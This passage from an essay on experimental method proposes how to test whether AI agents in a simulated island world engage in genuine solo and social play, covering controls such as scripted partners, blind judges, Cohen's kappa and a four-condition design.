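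Offering a shortcut is perhaps the most useful of these tests, but an agent may refuse because it doesn't understand the offer or because its training taught it that shortcuts are dishonest. The experimenter should therefore offer the same shortcut to copies of the agent whose assigned goal is to get blocks into the ring. If these copies drop the blocks in, but the agent insists on throwing them during its free time, neither confusion nor honesty explains the difference. Agents in the AI Village that let a chess engine choose their moves had been told to compete, so they show only how agents respond to a shortcut when assigned a goal.

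The island's hourly resets did not delete the agents' notes, so a record or a new technique could still be useful later. A proper test of erasure would delete the notes too. It would also need to control for the announcement's dramatic tone, because a language model told that its world is ending may well write a farewell. Other copies of the agents could read an equally solemn message about something irrelevant, such as the sky changing colour.

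Describing the agent as dutiful instead of curious in its persona prompt would test whether its play is only an act, but prompt wording also affects ordinary work. Everitt and colleagues found that a model did better work when told to "really go for it" and worse work when told that the answer didn't matter, though encouragement didn't bring the model up to its full ability. A moderate effect of the persona is therefore expected and wouldn't show that the play was only an act.

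An agent's own explanation of why it throws the ring is unreliable. Cloos and colleagues describe an agent that attributed the ring's long flights to its aerodynamic shape, although the island has no air. Since an agent can be wrong about how the ring flies, its stated reasons for throwing it also need checking.

The proof about rewards still applies to all these interventions, so some reward function will fit an agent that throws when the task gives no reward for throwing, cuts back when its energy is low, empties a full ring and carries on although everything will be erased. But that function would have to reward each of these responses, which would make it little more than a description of playing. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated goals as one way to avoid such tailored explanations.

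### Changing the partner

Formal measures are harder to use with two agents. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and that depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Motives are also hard to infer by observation. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) points out that actions alone don't reveal whether an agent that helps another is altruistic, expects a favour in return or is building a coalition.

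An experimenter can avoid some of this by controlling one of the two agents. Suppose the agents have begun throwing a block back and forth. Besides testing one agent alone or with a recording of its partner, the experimenter can replace the partner with a scripted one that responds, but only by fixed rules. The scripted partner might return every block in the same way and never start a round.

If the throwing lasts as long with a scripted partner as with a live one, the agent's play is directed at something that responds, and there is no evidence that it needs another player. If the throwing fades sooner with the script, the live partner adds something, though this may just be unpredictability. A second script that varies its returns at random would test that. There is little reason to think that the agent and its live partner are building on each other's moves unless the throwing lasts longer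 with the live partner than with either script.

The experimenter can also make a live partner stop in the middle of a round. An agent acting out of habit would keep throwing to the motionless partner, and one that was only imitating would probably stop too. An agent that was playing would probably try to restart the game, as a playful robot might in the block chase, but one working with its partner on a task might also try to get the partner moving again. To tell these two apart, the experimenter could add a machine that catches and returns blocks perfectly. An agent that needs the block moved should accept the machine as a substitute for its partner.

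To test for role reversal, the experimenter can make one agent twice as fast as the other. The faster agent should win nearly every chase in a serious contest, but in play it should sometimes slow down or let itself be caught. Language models are often agreeable, so the faster agent might give way even when it isn't playing. The experimenter can measure how often this happens by also testing pairs that compete for something they need.

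Play signals are the hardest to find, since nobody knows what a software agent's equivalent of a play bow would look like. A researcher could start with an ambiguous act, such as taking a partner's block, and check what comes just before it. If a jump precedes 40 of the 50 thefts in which the thief later returns the block, but only 10 of the 50 in which it keeps the block, the jump is a candidate signal. Testing 100 possible signals this way would produce about five false candidates at the usual 5 percent threshold, so the researcher should look for signals in half the pairs of agents and test them in the other half.

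On the island, the experimenter can delete the jump from the text the partner receives and leave the theft in, which would be nearly impossible to do with dogs. If the partner retaliates more often when it doesn't see the jump, the jump affects how it responds to the theft, as a play signal must.

### Judges who don't know the condition

All these tests depend on someone deciding which episodes look like play. A judge who knows that two agents had no task will probably find more play in their transcript than in the same transcript labelled as work. Agents mention their tasks, so removing the label isn't enough to hide this information. Judges should first see only a replay of the agents' movements, then read their words in a separate round. Some replays should show agents following scripts, stuck in loops or doing assigned tasks, to measure how often judges see play where there is none.

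Model judges can read far more than people can, but their ratings need to be checked against human ratings. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate computers, the researchers gave their model judge the agent's reasoning and actions with a text description of the screen, because this combination produced the best agreement with human ratings. A study of play could choose its judge's input in the same way, provided it measured the final agreement on new episodes. It should also use judges from more than one company, since copies of one model can agree because they make the same mistakes.

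Plain percentages of agreement can mislead, because two raters will agree on some episodes by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters judge 100 episodes. They agree that 30 are play and 50 are not, so pₒ is 0.80. They disagree on the other 20, and each rater calls ten of those play. Each rater therefore calls 40 episodes play in total. By chance, both would say "play" 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the time and "not play" 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of the time, so pₑ is 0.52. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58, a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

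The correction matters most when play is rare. If the raters agreed that only 2 episodes were play and 78 were not, and split the other 20 as before, they would still agree on 80 percent. But each would have called 12 episodes play and 88 not play, so chance agreement would be about 79 percent and kappa only 0.05.

In the first case, there are 30 episodes of play if both raters must agree and 50 if one is enough. Researchers should report the result under both rules. If agents seem to play more when others are present under only one rule, the finding depends on the disputed episodes.

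### Alone or together, with a task or without

A complete experiment on the island could vary whether agents live alone or in pairs, and whether they have no task or are told to build as many five-block towers as possible. Each of the four combinations would run in 60 worlds for ten hours, for a total of 360 agents and 3,600 agent-hours, about nine times as many as in the 13 main runs of the island study. The agents would have no persona file, and their memory templates would include no prompts for hypotheses or techniques. A solo agent would get 12 cubes, a rock and a ring, and a pair would get twice as many of each.

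The main measure would be the share of time in which two agents respond to each other in ways that blind judges class as play-like. Agents living alone can't be scored this way, but they can provide a baseline. The researchers would overlay the recordings of two solo agents as if they had shared an island, with their objects starting in different places. Judges would rate these made-up pairs and the real ones without knowing which were which. Any apparent chase between agents that never met is a coincidence, so the baseline measures how often judges mistake coincidence for play.

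Suppose real pairs spent 12 percent of their time in such exchanges without a task and 3 percent with one, while the made-up pairs spent 2 percent and 1 percent. Being together would then add 10 percentage points without a task and 2 with one. The 8-point difference is the effect to look for, because it is the extra time associated with being both together and without a task. The uncertainty of the result should be estimated from variation between whole worlds, not individual agents, because the two members of a pair influence each other.

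The judges would also record how much each agent played by itself, how varied the exchanges were, and how often the agents swapped roles. In the last two hours, the researchers would copy some of the worlds in the middle of an exchange and apply one of the main interventions to each copy. They would stop one partner, supply the outcome the agents seemed to be working towards, or make one agent twice as fast. A separate round of judging would cover the agents' messages, since a replay of movements can't show a riddle or a story.

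If company only makes agents livelier, each agent should play more by itself, while exchanges stay at the level of the made-up pairs. If the agents adopt joint projects, exchanges in real pairs should exceed that level but stop when the researchers finish the project for them. If the agents mostly amplify each other's behaviour, their exchanges should become less varied over the ten hours. If social play emerges, exchanges should exceed the level of the made-up pairs, stay varied, and decrease when there is a task. Agents should also try to restart a partner that has stopped, carry on after the researchers supply the outcome, and hold back when they are faster than their partner.

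It would count against emergent social play if free pairs showed no more play-like exchange than the made-up pairs, even though the same kind of agent plays when alone. The agents need to play when alone because agents that never play at all might just need a better model or a more interesting island. It would also count against social play if the exchanges exceeded the baseline but ended whenever the researchers supplied the outcome. The researchers should decide before the first run how small a difference they will treat as none. Even if none of the 60 free pairs played together, the true share of such pairs that do could still be as high as about 5 percent.
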